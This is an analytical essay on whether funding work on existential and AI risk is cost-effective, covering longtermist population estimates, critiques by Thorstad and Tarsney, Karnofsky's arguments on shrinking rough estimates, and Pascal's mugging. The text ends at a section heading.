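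But the percentages in the March 2025 draft look too high. Spending 15.8% of income for ten years costs about 1.6 years of income. According to the model, this removes two-thirds of the half percentage point of risk that spending can remove, or 0.33 percentage points. Jones values a life ten years from now at about 120 years of consumption, so the benefit is 0.0033 × 120 = 0.4 years of income, a quarter of the cost. The model seems to compare the whole benefit with the cost of one year of spending instead of all ten.

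The same spending would pay for itself if the initial risk were 5%, the median in the 2023 survey of AI researchers, because it would then be worth about two years of income. Jones's general point that selfish people could have good reason to spend heavily on a risk of a few per cent therefore still holds after the correction, but his claim that a 1% risk is enough does not hold at his baseline figures.

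Both studies use a government's standard, which is far easier to meet than a donor's. Shulman and Thornley's programme costs about $2.2 million per American life saved, well below the $7 million an agency would pay. But a donor who can save a life for around $5,000 has better options unless the programme's benefits to the rest of the world make up the difference. *Prioritizing x-risks may require caring about future people*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, roughly estimates that work on existential risk is about as cost-effective as the best near-term work if only people alive now count. A donor who strongly prioritizes such risks may therefore need another reason, which is usually the number of people who could live in the future.

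### Counting future people

Extinction would also prevent future generations from existing. Some people don't regard this as the same kind of loss as a death, so they count only the roughly 8 billion people alive today. The possible loss is far larger for those who give future lives the same weight as present ones.

In 2003, the philosopher Nick Bostrom made the astronomical waste argument, which holds that raising the chance that humanity eventually settles space is worth much more than getting there sooner. Each year of delay wastes resources that could have supported enormous numbers of people, but galaxies last for billions of years, while any delay we could affect would last for years or decades. Tarsney's *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* cites Bostrom's estimate that computers powered by an average star could support the equivalent of 10^25 happy human lives at a time.

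*The Case for Strong Longtermism* (Greaves and MacAskill, 2021) defends a strong version of longtermism, the view that effects on the far future matter most, or very much, in deciding what we should do now. It gives a range of scenarios.

| Scenario | Duration | Lives per century | Future lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earth, for about as long as a typical mammal species | 1 million years | 10^10 | 10^14 |
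| Solar System | 10 billion years | 10^19 | 10^27 |
| Milky Way | 10 trillion years | 10^25 | 10^36 |
| Milky Way, with conscious digital minds | 10 trillion years | 10^34 | 10^45 |

The largest scenarios account for most of the expected number of future lives. A 0.01% chance that biological humans fill the Milky Way adds 0.0001 × 10^36 = 10^32 lives to the expected total, and how the other 99.99% is divided among smaller futures hardly changes that total. According to *Paper summary*, a forum post about their paper, Greaves and MacAskill conclude that any reasonable estimate is at least 10^24.

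A grant that reduces the chance of extinction by one basis point, or 0.01 percentage points, saves 800,000 of the people alive today in expectation. It saves another 10 billion lives if 10^14 future lives are at stake, and another 10^20 if 10^24 are. At that scale, almost any reduction in risk seems to justify almost any cost.

Shulman and Thornley think this makes the argument useless to a democratic government. A government that acted on it would have reason to pay researchers large salaries to stay away from slightly risky technologies, keep trained survivors in permanently isolated colonies, and cut pensions and medical care to fund these measures. Voters would soon remove that government, so they recommend that governments use ordinary cost-benefit analysis and add projects that mainly benefit the far future, such as refuges, only as far as citizens are willing to pay for them. Private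 donors don't need voters' consent, so whether the argument works for them depends on whether the figures are right.

### Three objections to the large figures

The philosopher David Thorstad accepts for the sake of argument that future lives count fully and that donors should maximise expected value, but he still thinks the usual estimates of the value of reducing existential risk are many orders of magnitude too high. *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (Thorstad, 2023) starts with a calculation that Bostrom published in 2013. If a billion people live on Earth at any given time for the next billion years, there will be about 10^16 future lives. Bostrom inferred that lowering existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least 100 million lives.

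The inference works only if the reduction applies to the *cumulative* risk, meaning the chance of a catastrophe at any time in the billion years. For humanity to have even a one in 100 million chance of surviving all 10 million centuries, the average risk per century must be below two in a million. Ord puts the risk for this century at one in six. The seemingly minuscule improvement would therefore require making the world about 100,000 times safer, and keeping it that way long after anyone alive today could have much influence.

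Thorstad next objects that preventing one catastrophe saves less than the whole future, because another from a different source may soon follow. He uses an estimate by Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who considered spending $250 billion to reduce the risk of biological extinction by 1% of its current level. One version of their model put the cost at between $0.13 and $5 per year of life saved. When Thorstad assumes a total risk of 20% per century and lets the spending affect only the present century, the cost rises to between $250 and $1,000, which is worse than the roughly $100 he takes as the standard for global health.

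He also doubts that the future population will come near what the Earth could support. Birth rates have fallen below two children per woman in most rich countries and many poorer ones. He cites a projection by Michael Geruso and Dean Spears in which the world average settles at 1.66. The population would then shrink, and only 20 to 30 billion more people would ever be born, even without a catastrophe. With 30 billion, one basis point saves about 3 million future lives, roughly four times the figure for people alive today.

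The population objection is the weakest of the three. It extends a trend of about sixty years over many centuries, and leaves out digital minds, which could multiply regardless of birth rates. Greaves and MacAskill's point about averages also applies. Someone who is 99% sure of the projection, but gives a 1% chance to Greaves and MacAskill's smallest scenario of 10^14 lives, should still expect a trillion lives, so the low figure holds only for people who are even more certain of the projection.

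### How continuing risk shrinks a single reduction

The objection about other risks is more powerful, and its effect is easy to calculate. Suppose that a grant lowers the chance of extinction this year by one basis point and does nothing afterwards. Humanity then faces the same risk, r, every year. If it survives this year, the number of further years it can expect is:

**(1 − r) + (1 − r)² + (1 − r)³ + … = (1 − r) / r, or about 1/r**

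A stable population of 8 billion with an average lifespan of 80 years has 100 million births a year.

| Risk in each later year | Expected further years | Future births | Future lives saved by one basis point |
|---|---|---|---|
| None for a billion years | 1 billion | 10^17 | 10 trillion |
| 1 in 1 million | 1 million | 100 trillion | 10 billion |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10,000 | 1 trillion | 100 million |
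| 1 in 500 | 500 | 50 billion | 5 million |

A yearly risk of 1 in 500 amounts to about 18% per century, close to Ord's figure for this century. If that yearly risk continued, the reduction would be worth two million times less than in a perfectly safe future. It would still save six times as many future people as present ones, so counting future generations would strengthen the case for the grant without making it overwhelming.

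In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad concludes from this kind of model that if the danger is permanent, a higher existential risk makes reducing it less valuable. A higher risk means a shorter future, so there is less to save. Doubling the risk in every century halves the value of reducing this century's risk by one percentage point. This is surprising because people who are alarmed about existential risk usually think their alarm makes reducing it more important.

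The main reply is that the danger may be temporary. Carl Sagan described a "time of perils", in which a civilisation has gained the power to destroy itself but hasn't yet learned to control that power. If humanity gets through it, the risk falls and stays low. Thorstad's own figures show how much this would change. He assumes a 20% risk per century during the dangerous period and a grant that cuts this century's risk by a tenth. The table gives the grant's value in centuries of human life at today's level.

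| Risk per century afterwards | Danger lasts 2 centuries | Danger lasts 10 centuries | Danger lasts 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 2.8 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 26.9 | 0.1 |

The grant has enormous value only if the danger ends soon and the later risk is very low. Thorstad is unconvinced by the reasons for expecting this. Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will become wiser, but don't explain how that would cut the risk a thousandfold. The economist Leopold Aschenbrenner argues more precisely that as societies grow richer, they care less about additional consumption and spend more on safety. Thorstad answers that the greatest dangers come from new technology, not consumption, and that countries tend to leave one another to pay for protecting the world.

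He deliberately leaves out the argument that matters most here, that advanced AI could itself end the dangerous period. For example, it might put civilisation under the control of a single body capable of managing every other risk. Preventing an AI catastrophe would then be worth much more than preventing most others, because a good outcome would also remove many later threats. Nobody has shown that this is likely, and such a concentration of power would carry its own dangers.

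*Extinction risk and longtermism*, a reply to Thorstad, adds that the yearly risk could be far below 0.1% even if it never changes. Uncertainty about the risk favours this side of the argument. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the yearly risk stays at 1 in 500 and a 10% chance that it falls to 1 in a million. The expected number of further years is:

**(0.9 × 500) + (0.1 × 1,000,000) = 100,450**

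That is 200 times as many as in the pessimistic case alone. A sceptic who puts a low value on the future has to be almost certain that the danger will last.

### Effects that fade

A grant's effect can also disappear without a second catastrophe. If humanity died out, another intelligent species might evolve and build a civilisation in our place, in which case preventing our extinction would make less difference to the distant future. Tarsney's model combines everything that could cancel a grant's effect into one yearly rate, which works like the risk in the calculation above.

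Tarsney compares two ways of spending $1 million. It could fund public health programmes, which would produce about 10,000 years of healthy life, or it could go towards reducing the chance that humanity dies out in the next thousand years. To get a very conservative estimate of that reduction, he supposes that humanity could lower the risk by one percentage point if everyone worked on nothing else for the whole thousand years. He then works out how much of that labour $1 million would buy, and gets a proportional reduction of 2 × 10^−14, or one in 50 trillion.

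If humanity stays on Earth, with 6 billion years of healthy life lived each calendar year, and the yearly rate of cancelling events is 1 in 10,000, the grant's long-term benefit is:

**(2 × 10^−14) × 6 billion × 10,000 = 1.2 years of healthy life**

Public health is then more than 8,000 times better. The longtermist grant would be better only if the yearly rate were below about 1 in 80 million, which Tarsney considers extremely demanding. If humanity starts settling other stars in a thousand years and expands at a tenth of the speed of light, the grant is better at any yearly rate below about 1 in 7,400. This threshold is higher because the number of stars within reach grows roughly with the cube of the distance travelled. Thorstad assumes slower expansion, with settlers taking a thousand years to fill each new planet before they move on, which lowers the threshold to about 1 in 69,000.

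Tarsney concludes that a donor who seeks only to maximise expected value should probably still favour the far future, because even a small chance of a stable, spacefaring civilisation outweighs everything else. But he worries that this argument may depend on tiny probabilities of enormous benefits.

The result depends at least as much on what the $1 million achieves. Tarsney also mentions a 2017 estimate by Benjamin Todd, which implies that $1 million could lower the risk by one in 10 million. With that figure, the Earth-only benefit rises from 1.2 years of healthy life to 6 million, and the grant easily beats public health even if humanity never settles space.

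### Better futures

All these calculations treat survival as the goal, but a future in which humanity survives might still go badly. In Better Futures, a series of essays from 2025, William MacAskill argued that improving the future we get if we survive may matter more than making survival likelier. The expected value of the future is the chance of survival multiplied by how good things are if we survive. Suppose that humanity has an 80% chance of surviving, but that the future it would then reach is only 10% as good as the best one possible:

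- Now: 0.8 × 10% = 8% of the best possible value
- If survival were certain: 1 × 10% = 10%
- If the surviving future were as good as possible: 0.8 × 100% = 80%

Perfect safety adds 2 percentage points and a perfect future adds 72, or 36 times as much. A funder that accepts figures like these should look for ways to shape who controls advanced AI, how people use it, and how they treat digital minds, as well as ways to prevent AI from killing everyone.

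However, the comparison measures only how much improvement is possible, not how much of it a grant can achieve. Tarsney suggests that later generations could relatively easily undo better institutions and values, or adopt them if we don't, whereas extinction is very hard to reverse. An improvement that fades after a century is worth little on the scale of these calculations. Tarsney's point would be weaker if advanced AI allowed whoever controlled it to fix laws and values in place for a very long time.

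### The price of a basis point

A donor also needs to know what the next dollar buys. Suppose that $1 billion lowers the chance of extinction by one basis point. Counting only the 8 billion people alive today:

- Expected lives saved: 8 billion × 0.0001 = 800,000
- Cost per life: $1 billion / 800,000 = $1,250

If the same $1 billion buys only a tenth of a basis point, it saves 80,000 lives at $12,500 each.

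GiveWell's best-studied programmes save a life for around $5,000. By comparison, the AI grant is four times as good at the first price and two and a half times worse at the second, and the two are equal when a basis point costs $4 billion. A donor who counts only present people therefore needs to know the price to within a factor of a few, but the published estimates differ by much more than that.

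Todd's figure comes from a judgement that $100 billion could reduce the risk of extinction by one percentage point. *Against longtermism*, a critic's essay, quotes a passage, apparently from an earlier draft of Greaves and MacAskill's paper, with the assumption that $1 billion of well-chosen grants would reduce the risk from AI by 0.001 percentage points. Shulman and Thornley's programme has two prices, one for a cautious 0.1-point reduction and one for the 0.5-point reduction they think more likely. Millett and Snyder-Beattie's $250 billion reduces risk by 0.02 percentage points if biological risk is 2% per century, their highest estimate. In Jones's baseline, spending a year of American GDP, about $31 trillion, reduces risk by 0.25 percentage points.

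The last column of the table assumes that the catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people.

| Estimate | Risk it covers | Price of a basis point | Cost per present life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Todd, 2017 | Extinction from any cause | $1 billion | $1,250 |
| Shulman and Thornley, likelier case | Nuclear war, pandemics and AI | $8 billion | $10,000 |
| Draft quoted in *Against longtermism* | AI | $10 billion | $12,500 |
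| Shulman and Thornley, cautious case | Nuclear war, pandemics and AI | $40 billion | $50,000 |
| Millett and Snyder-Beattie, highest risk | Biology | $125 billion | $156,000 |
| Jones, baseline | AI | $1.2 trillion | $1.6 million |
| Tarsney, lower bound | Extinction within 1,000 years | $5 quadrillion | $6 billion |

If future people don't count, only Todd's price beats that of GiveWell's programmes. But averaging the estimates would be a mistake, because they serve different purposes. Tarsney wanted a number that was almost certainly too pessimistic. Jones considered sums so large that the best opportunities would be fully funded long before the money ran out. A philanthropist who can pick the most promising projects should do better than either estimate suggests.

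The more serious problem is that these prices are judgements about what a large amount of money ought to achieve, and nobody reached any of them by observing a reduction in risk. Funders can't correct them from experience either, because a world where the chance of extinction was 5% looks just like one where it was 4.99%. A funder can check whether a grant trained researchers or produced a method that AI companies adopted, but it then has to guess how much that lowered the risk, and the estimated price depends mostly on this guess.

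Future people make precision less important. If the yearly risk stays at 1 in 500, a basis point saves 5.8 million present and future lives, and the price at which AI grants match GiveWell's rises from $4 billion to $29 billion. If the later risk falls to 1 in a million, it rises to about $50 trillion, above every estimate in the table except Tarsney's deliberately low bound. (This ignores any long-term benefits of saving lives from malaria, which a full comparison would include.)

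### Neglect and diminishing returns

The price of removing a basis point of risk should rise as a field grows, because funders tend to support the most promising people and projects first. In Jones's model, the first year's GDP spent removes 25 basis points, the second removes 12.5, and the third about 6, so the price doubles each time. Tarsney argues that humanity has so far spent very little on its long-term survival, so the next dollar should achieve more than the average dollar would if everyone contributed.

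Neglectedness matters because extra money tends to achieve less in a field that already spends a lot. One simple model is that every doubling of a field's spending lowers the risk by the same amount. Adding $1 million to a field that spends $10 million is then about a seventh of a doubling, while adding it to a field that spends $1 billion is about a seven-hundredth. In this model, the same grant achieves roughly a hundredth as much in the larger field, even if the problem is just as big and the work is just as good.

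The actual curve could have a different shape, with returns rising for a while before they fall. A new field may achieve little with its first few million dollars, until it has enough trained people and a shared idea of what to work on. Progress in AI can also create opportunities, because researchers can run experiments on today's systems that were impossible in 2016. But it would be surprising if a grant to a field that has grown a hundredfold still achieved as much as one of its first grants.

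The value of another grant also depends on why the danger is neglected. Shulman and Thornley describe a measure that would cost $1 trillion and lower the risk by 0.1 percentage points. By their cautious figures, it would be too expensive for the United States alone but worthwhile for a group of countries that shared the cost. Each country is tempted to wait for the others. Jones told Gilson that AI companies face a similar problem, because a company that slows down may only let a less careful rival get ahead. This kind of neglect can persist after everyone has heard of the danger, so a donor may still find useful work that nobody else has a reason to fund. If people neglected the danger only because they didn't know about it, publicity will end the neglect, and governments and companies will pay for much of what the donor would have supported.

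### Where the small probability is now

Since 2016, AI has become a more important cause but a less neglected one, so the next dollar can do less good than before even though the problem is bigger. Suppose that the chance of transformative AI has risen from 10% to 90%, and that the chance of catastrophe if it arrives has stayed at 10%. The overall risk has then risen from 1% to 9%, which makes the problem nine times as important. But if the field has grown so much that a grant now removes only a hundredth of the share of the risk that it used to, the next dollar does about a tenth as much good as it did in 2016.

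Neglectedness can also change much more than importance, because a field can grow a thousandfold, while a probability that starts at 10% can rise at most tenfold.

In 2016, much of the argument was about whether the scenario was too unlikely to take seriously. Now the smallest number in the calculation is the grant's own effect. If a basis point costs $1 billion, a $1 million grant has a one in 10 million chance of preventing extinction. GiveWell's programmes would save about 200 lives with the same money, so the grant matches them if its chance of success is at least:

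**200 / 8 billion = 1 in 40 million**

Karnofsky's 10% floor applies to the arrival of transformative AI, not to the chance that a grant prevents extinction. Even a funder who was certain that transformative AI is coming, and fairly sure that it is dangerous, would be paying for a very small chance of preventing extinction. The chance looks less extreme for a whole programme, since $1 billion spent at the same rate would buy a one in 10,000 chance, but each new grant still has to be worth its cost.

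## Correcting for estimates that are too high

A funder that compares many estimates of what its money could achieve will tend to choose one that is too high, even when each estimate is as likely to be too low as too high.

### The optimizer's curse

Suppose three grants are equally good, and a funder's estimate of each one is wrong by some random amount. The funder picks the grant with the highest estimate, which is probably one it overestimated. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect the optimizer's curse. If the true value of every grant is 0 and the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, the highest of three estimates is 0.85 on average, so the funder should expect the grant it picks to fall short of its estimate by that much. The average rises to 1.54 with ten grants and 3.24 with a thousand, even though the true value of every grant is still 0.

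The disappointment is smaller when the grants' true values differ, because the grant with the highest estimate is then more likely to be the best one. The 2006 paper understated how much disappointment remains because of a mistake in its simulation, and Smith and Winkler (2007) published a correction. The correction covers three options with evenly spaced true values, and gives both the gaps between those values and the disappointment in standard deviations of the estimation error.

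| Gap between neighbouring true values | Chance of choosing the best option | Expected disappointment |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 0.85 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.54 |
| 2 | 92% | 0.21 |
| 3 | 98% | 0.07 |

If all the estimates are equally unreliable and the funder knows nothing else about the options, the option with the highest estimate is still the best choice. The curse does more damage when some estimates are much rougher than others. Suppose a funder is comparing a proven programme worth 5, measured with an error of 1, with ten speculative projects worth nothing, each measured with an error of 10. The highest of the ten speculative estimates averages about 15 and exceeds the estimate for the proven programme 97% of the time, so a funder that trusted its estimates would nearly always choose a worthless project.

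Donors who avoid explicit calculations are still prone to overestimating the option they choose. Coverage Critic's *The Optimizer's Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions* (2019) points out that a donor who relies on informal judgement is also picking the most promising of several uncertain options.

### Karnofsky's 2011 argument

Five years before his essay on hits, Karnofsky made a related argument in GiveWell's *Why we can't take expected value estimates literally (even when they're unbiased)* (2011). He criticised people who multiply several rough guesses together and act on the answer because they think it is as likely to be too low as too high. He argued that this reasoning could lead you to let a child drown. Saving the child would ruin your $1,000 suit, and you might make a wild guess that $1,000 of medical research would save two lives.

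He compared the problem to online reviews. A restaurant with three reviews averaging 5 stars is probably not better than one with 200 reviews averaging 4.75. BeerAdvocate, a website that ranks beers, dealt with this by adding ten imaginary reviews of 3.66, the site's average, to each beer's real ones. By that rule, the restaurants would score:

- Three reviews: (3 × 5 + 10 × 3.66) / 13 = 3.97
- 200 reviews: (200 × 4.75 + 10 × 3.66) / 210 = 4.70

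The imaginary reviews act as a prior, which is what someone expects before seeing the estimate. Statisticians call the move towards the prior shrinkage. In Karnofsky's version, for which Dario Amodei worked out the mathematics, the prior and the estimate's error both follow a bell curve, or normal distribution. The adjusted estimate is an average of the prior mean and the original estimate, each weighted by the inverse of its variance (its standard deviation squared):

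**adjusted estimate = (prior mean / prior variance + estimate / error variance) / (1 / prior variance + 1 / error variance)**

If the prior has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, this simplifies to estimate / (1 + error²):

- Estimate of 10 with an error of 1: 10 / (1 + 1) = 5
- Estimate of 100 with an error of 10: 100 / (1 + 100) = 0.99

The option with the lower estimate is therefore about five times as good. When the error is as large as the estimate itself, X, the corrected estimate is X / (X² + 1), which falls as X rises above 1. It is 0.5 for an estimate of 1, 0.1 for an estimate of 10 and 0.01 for an estimate of 100.

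More evidence helps if it is independent. In GiveWell's *Maximizing cost-effectiveness via critical inquiry*, published later in 2011, Karnofsky considered several equally rough estimates that all equal X. With K independent estimates, the adjusted figure can reach at most √K / 2, which is 0.5 for one estimate, 1 for four and 5 for a hundred. But calculations that share data and assumptions are far from independent, so he recommended checking a charity's claims from many angles instead of refining a single calculation.

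A commenter, Ron Noble, noticed a strange feature of this model. Because the error grows in both directions, a higher estimate also makes it more likely that the charity is one of the worst in the world. Karnofsky accepted that the model was a simplification, but found its conclusion natural. If he had calculated that bednets save a life for $0.0001, he would have suspected a mistake.

### Why the prior decides the dispute

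In the worked example, both estimates are ten times as large as their errors, so chance alone would be very unlikely to produce either one if the true value were zero. The formula still reduces the estimate of 100 to about 1, because a normal prior makes a true value of 100 practically impossible.

Carl Shulman objected in the comments that no evidence could convince somebody with such a prior that one charity was 100 times as good as another at the 90th percentile. Yet vaccinations in poor countries appear to save lives hundreds of times more cheaply than typical charitable spending in rich ones. He also argued that the prior leads to an absurd conclusion. If humanity has a reasonable chance of a long future, cheap projects such as tracking asteroids are immensely valuable. The normal prior rules out any charity being that valuable, so somebody who holds it must conclude that humanity has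 no reasonable chance of a long future.

A heavy-tailed prior gives very different results. The table compares the normal prior with a Pareto prior that has a shape parameter (a) of 1.5, a minimum of 1 and a mean of 3. The two priors use different units, so their results are best compared by the fraction of each estimate that remains after correction.

| Estimate | Error | Adjusted, normal prior | Adjusted, Pareto prior |
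|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 5 | 9.7 |
| 100 | 10 | 1 | 97 |
| 100 | 100 | 0.01 | 3 |

With the Pareto prior, the adjustment barely changes a large estimate with good evidence. A very rough estimate adds almost no information, so the adjusted figure stays at the prior mean of 3. Karnofsky's warning about rough estimates therefore holds under both priors, but his suspicion of large estimates depends on the normal prior.

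The errors in a long calculation usually multiply, so a funder is more likely to be wrong by a factor of ten than by plus or minus ten. With the same Pareto prior and multiplicative errors, a sufficiently large estimate shrinks by a fixed proportion:

**adjusted estimate = estimate × e^(−s²)**

Here s is the natural logarithm of the typical error factor. The correction reduces an estimate that is typically wrong by a factor of two to 62% of its original value, and one that is typically wrong by a factor of ten to 0.5%. An option with the second kind of estimate would have to look about 200 times as good as a precisely measured alternative to match it. But the proportion doesn't depend on the size of the estimate, so an option that looks a million times as good would still rank higher.

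Karnofsky agreed that a normal prior over lives saved was unrealistic. In the comments on *Maximizing cost-effectiveness via critical inquiry*, he suggested that the crucial question was whether the prior chance of having at least a given impact falls faster than the impact rises, as it does for a Pareto distribution when *a* is above 1. If it does, he expected his broad conclusions to hold, though he hadn't proved it. The multiplicative example gives reason to doubt this, because *a* is 1.5 there, yet higher estimates never become less attractive.

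Donors can't look up the right prior. Karnofsky asked whether a donor should compare a deworming charity with other deworming charities, all health charities, or all altruistic spending, and none of those averages was available. Another commenter, David Barry, showed how much the assumed spread matters. Suppose a charity that saves a life for $100 is more cost-effective than 95% of charities. A typical charity then saves a life for about $260 if the middle 95% of charities differ by a factor of 10, and for about $4,500 if they differ by a factor of 10,000.

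Companies that test changes to their products can correct inflated estimates more easily than funders trying to prevent extinction. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (2025) describes a method for correcting the results of the tests that companies select. Companies can base the method's prior on data from many comparable experiments, but these funders have no such record.

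### Does shrinkage defeat giving to reduce existential risk?

The LessWrong post with the metawidget example, *Bayesian Adjustment Does Not Defeat Existential Risk Charity*, is the most detailed reply to Karnofsky. Steven Kaas wrote it in 2013 with funding from MIRI, which had an obvious stake in the answer.

Kaas first warns against counting the same doubt twice. If an estimator has already shrunk an estimate from 10 to 5, a reader who treats the 5 as unadjusted will shrink it again, to 2.5. Readers should adjust only for differences between their prior and the estimator's.

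His main argument is that only an extreme prior could make work on existential risk a bad investment. He cites an estimate by Anna Salamon that AI risk research would save eight existing lives per dollar in expectation, 8,000 times as many as an aid charity that saves a life for $1,000. If either her estimate is exactly right or the research saves no lives, aid is better only if the chance that she is right is below one in 8,000. Counting future generations would lower that threshold much further.

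Kaas also shows that evidence can overcome a fairly sceptical prior. He supposes that one charity in 1,000 can save at least 1,000 lives per $1 million, and one in a million can save at least 100,000. A given charity is a thousand times less likely to be in the second group than the first, but the payoff is a hundred times larger, so the claim that it is in the second group needs only about ten times as much support from the evidence to have the same expected value. People often find evidence far stronger than that. For example, you can recognize a friend in a foreign country, even though the prior odds against any given person there being someone you know may be billions to one.

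The argument about extreme priors works only when the claimed advantage is enormous. At the lowest price in the previous section, an AI grant saves present lives for $1,250 each, which is four times as cost-effective as GiveWell's $5,000. A 75% chance that the estimate is worthless would remove that advantage. Shrinkage can easily do the same if a donor counts only people alive today, but a donor who counts 10^24 future lives would need to be almost certain the estimate was wrong before rejecting the grant.

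Karnofsky replied that he agreed with the post's title and always had. He thought shrinkage ruled out only charities that offer no strong argument that they can make a difference and rely on the claim that even a tiny chance of success is enough. A charity's case has to show that it is likely to have an impact. He and Kaas might disagree about how strong that case must be, but he believed neither of them considered the standard trivial or impossible to meet.

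He also explained that his prior was about how good an action is compared with other actions, including their indirect effects. Saving one person from malaria may also slightly change the distant future, so an advocate who counts such effects only for work on existential risk will exaggerate that work's advantage. Kaas had considered this and still thought direct work on safety would do much more, because it would be a coincidence if the best way to save lives now were also the best way to protect the future.

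In *Modeling Extreme Model Uncertainty*, Karnofsky (2014) distinguished an action's outcome from its expected value. A naive investor who makes 100 investments may make enormous gains on several of them, even though each one had a negative expected value at the time. A funder can likewise believe that a few grants will do most of the good and still be sceptical when somebody claims to have found one.

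With his more formal model, he wanted to show that his conclusions didn't depend on a normal prior. But his worked example uses medians, because very heavy tails gave unrealistically high means. He said the same points applied to means. However, a hits-based funder cares about the mean, which rare successes can raise far above the median, so the example supports his claim less than it seems to.

### Sequence thinking and cluster thinking

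If nobody can agree on a prior, a funder needs another way to limit the influence of rough estimates. Karnofsky proposed cluster thinking in GiveWell's *Sequence thinking vs. cluster thinking* (2014). In cluster thinking, a person considers several separate arguments and limits the weight of each according to its reliability. In sequence thinking, they instead break a decision into steps, make a best guess at each, and accept whatever conclusion follows.

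His example compares a charity that vaccinates children with one that does research to make space colonisation more likely. A sequence thinker estimates the lives saved per dollar by each, then applies discounts for uncertainty, weak management and so on. The vaccine charity gets two discounts of 50%. The space charity gets discounts of 95%, 75%, 80% and 95%:

- Vaccines: 0.5 × 0.5 = 1/4 of the original estimate
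- Space: 0.05 × 0.25 × 0.2 × 0.05 = 1/8,000 of the original estimate

Even after these penalties, the space charity has the higher estimate if its original estimate was more than 2,000 times as high. That could easily be the case if the future population is large enough.

A cluster thinker counts the same calculation as one point in favour of the space charity, but gives it little weight because it is so uncertain. They choose the vaccine charity because it has a more reliable estimate, better management, more support from experts, and a better record among similar charities. They give a shaky argument that one cause is 100,000 times as good as another no more weight than a shaky one that it is ten times as good.

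Karnofsky thought cluster thinking led to better decisions. One missing or badly estimated step can ruin a sequence of reasoning, and he expected such mistakes to make unusual plans look too good more often than too bad. Successful forecasters tend to combine several models, and would treat a result that differed from the rest by a factor of 10 billion as a probable error. He also worried that people who let one goal dominate their reasoning could use it to justify serious harm.

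Some causes may really be thousands of times better than others, and a rule that limits the weight of every uncertain argument would make a funder miss them. Cluster thinking is also hard for outsiders to check, because a person can rarely list all their reasons and weights. It can favour conventional opinion, and the result may depend on how someone divides up the arguments. For example, expert opinion and a charity's reputation may look like two separate points when the reputation comes from the same experts.

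Karnofsky acknowledged several of these problems. He had been slow to accept some ideas that he later thought extremely important, including longtermists' views on which global catastrophes were most worrying, because he hadn't realized how much work had gone into the arguments. He thought the world needed more sequence thinking, which is better for finding new ideas and exposing assumptions to criticism. He preferred to use it for investigation and cluster thinking for most final decisions.

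### Did Karnofsky contradict himself?

In 2011, Karnofsky preferred "strong evidence that donations can do a lot of good" to weak evidence that they could do far more, but in 2016 he dropped the requirement for strong evidence. His 2011 formula discounted rough estimates more heavily the larger they were, while his best-and-worst-case rule favoured projects with large best cases. On this reading, he had adopted much of the approach he once criticised.

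In his defence, a low chance of success is different from an unreliable estimate. His 2014 paper on uncertainty compares two chances to win $100. One depends on a fair coin landing heads, and the other on a little-known business going public, which someone guesses is 50% likely. Both have an expected value of $50, but only the coin's figure is reliable. Shrinkage would hardly change the estimated value of a grant with a well-established 10% chance of preventing 5,000 deaths, even though the grant would probably fail.

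Karnofsky had also said in 2014 that he wasn't against long shots and had always considered GiveWell one. He would support them if the odds were "robustly above a certain level", or if there were other good reasons to. His estimate of at least 10% for transformative AI fits that condition. He stated it two years before making AI a priority, so he didn't invent it to justify that decision. Deep knowledge of a field, which Open Philanthropy demanded in 2016, can also make estimates more reliable.

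The principles are therefore consistent, and Karnofsky openly said that he had changed his mind about how far people could succeed without feedback. It is harder to show that the bet on AI met his own standard, because the floor didn't cover the least certain number, a grant's effect on the danger. Suppose the estimate of AI's arrival could be wrong by a factor of 2 and the estimate of the grant's effect by a factor of 100. If the errors are independent, the typical error in their product is a factor of about 105, and a perfect forecast of AI's arrival would only reduce this to 100.

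The agreement among Karnofsky's advisers may also have been weaker evidence than it appeared. They included close friends who had discussed the subject together, so their errors were unlikely to be independent. In an invented example, if six people's estimates have errors of the same typical size and each pair of errors has a correlation of 0.8, their average is only as informative as 6 / (1 + 5 × 0.8) = 1.2 independent estimates.

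Coefficient Giving's more recent warning about its own optimism goes part of the way back towards the 2011 argument.

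## Tiny probabilities of enormous payoffs

If the payoff is large enough, a bet can have an enormous expected value even when its probability of success, corrected for estimation error, is tiny. A funder that maximizes expected value would then make bets that almost everyone finds absurd.

### Pascal's mugging

Yudkowsky (2007), in *Pascal's Mugging*, imagined a stranger who threatens to use magic powers from outside our universe to kill 3^^^^3 people unless he is given five dollars. The arrows stand for repeated exponentiation. 3^^3 is 3^27, or about 7.6 trillion, 3^^^3 is a tower of exponents 7.6 trillion threes high, and 3^^^^3 is vastly bigger. Yudkowsky argued that the threat is very improbable, but not nearly as improbable as the number is large. One standard way of setting probabilities before seeing evidence penalises a hypothesis for the length of its shortest description, and 3^^^^3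 can be described in a few symbols.

Bostrom (2009) retold the story in *Pascal's mugging*, with smaller numbers and a promise instead of a threat. A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks Pascal for his wallet, which is worth one happy day to Pascal. In return, the mugger promises to use magic to give him 1,000 quadrillion extra happy days. Pascal puts the chance that the mugger will deliver at one in 10 quadrillion.

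- Keep the wallet: 1 happy day
- Hand it over: 10^18 × 10^−16 = 100 happy days

Pascal values each day equally and has no upper limit on value, so he hands over the wallet. If he assigned the promise a lower probability, the mugger could make up for it by promising more.

The objection that some other being could just as easily reward Pascal for refusing works fairly well against Pascal's original wager, where rival gods all offer infinite rewards, but less well when the payoffs are finite. Yudkowsky pointed out that the probabilities would then have to cancel exactly, and any tiny difference between them would still dominate the decision.

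Shrinkage, or adjusting estimates toward a prior expectation, doesn't solve the problem either. In *Planning for Pascal's Mugging* (Russell 2022), a friend advises Pascal to allow for errors in his estimates of small probabilities. In one of the paper's models, Pascal expects the true probability to be around 10^−16, and his estimates are typically wrong by a factor of 1,000. If he estimates 10^−12, he should divide it by 225. He would then refuse an offer that seemed worth 100 times his wallet but accept one that seemed worth 1,000 times his wallet. He should also raise estimates that are surprisingly low, which makes him more willing to pay a mugger who looks especially dishonest.

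### The case for fanaticism

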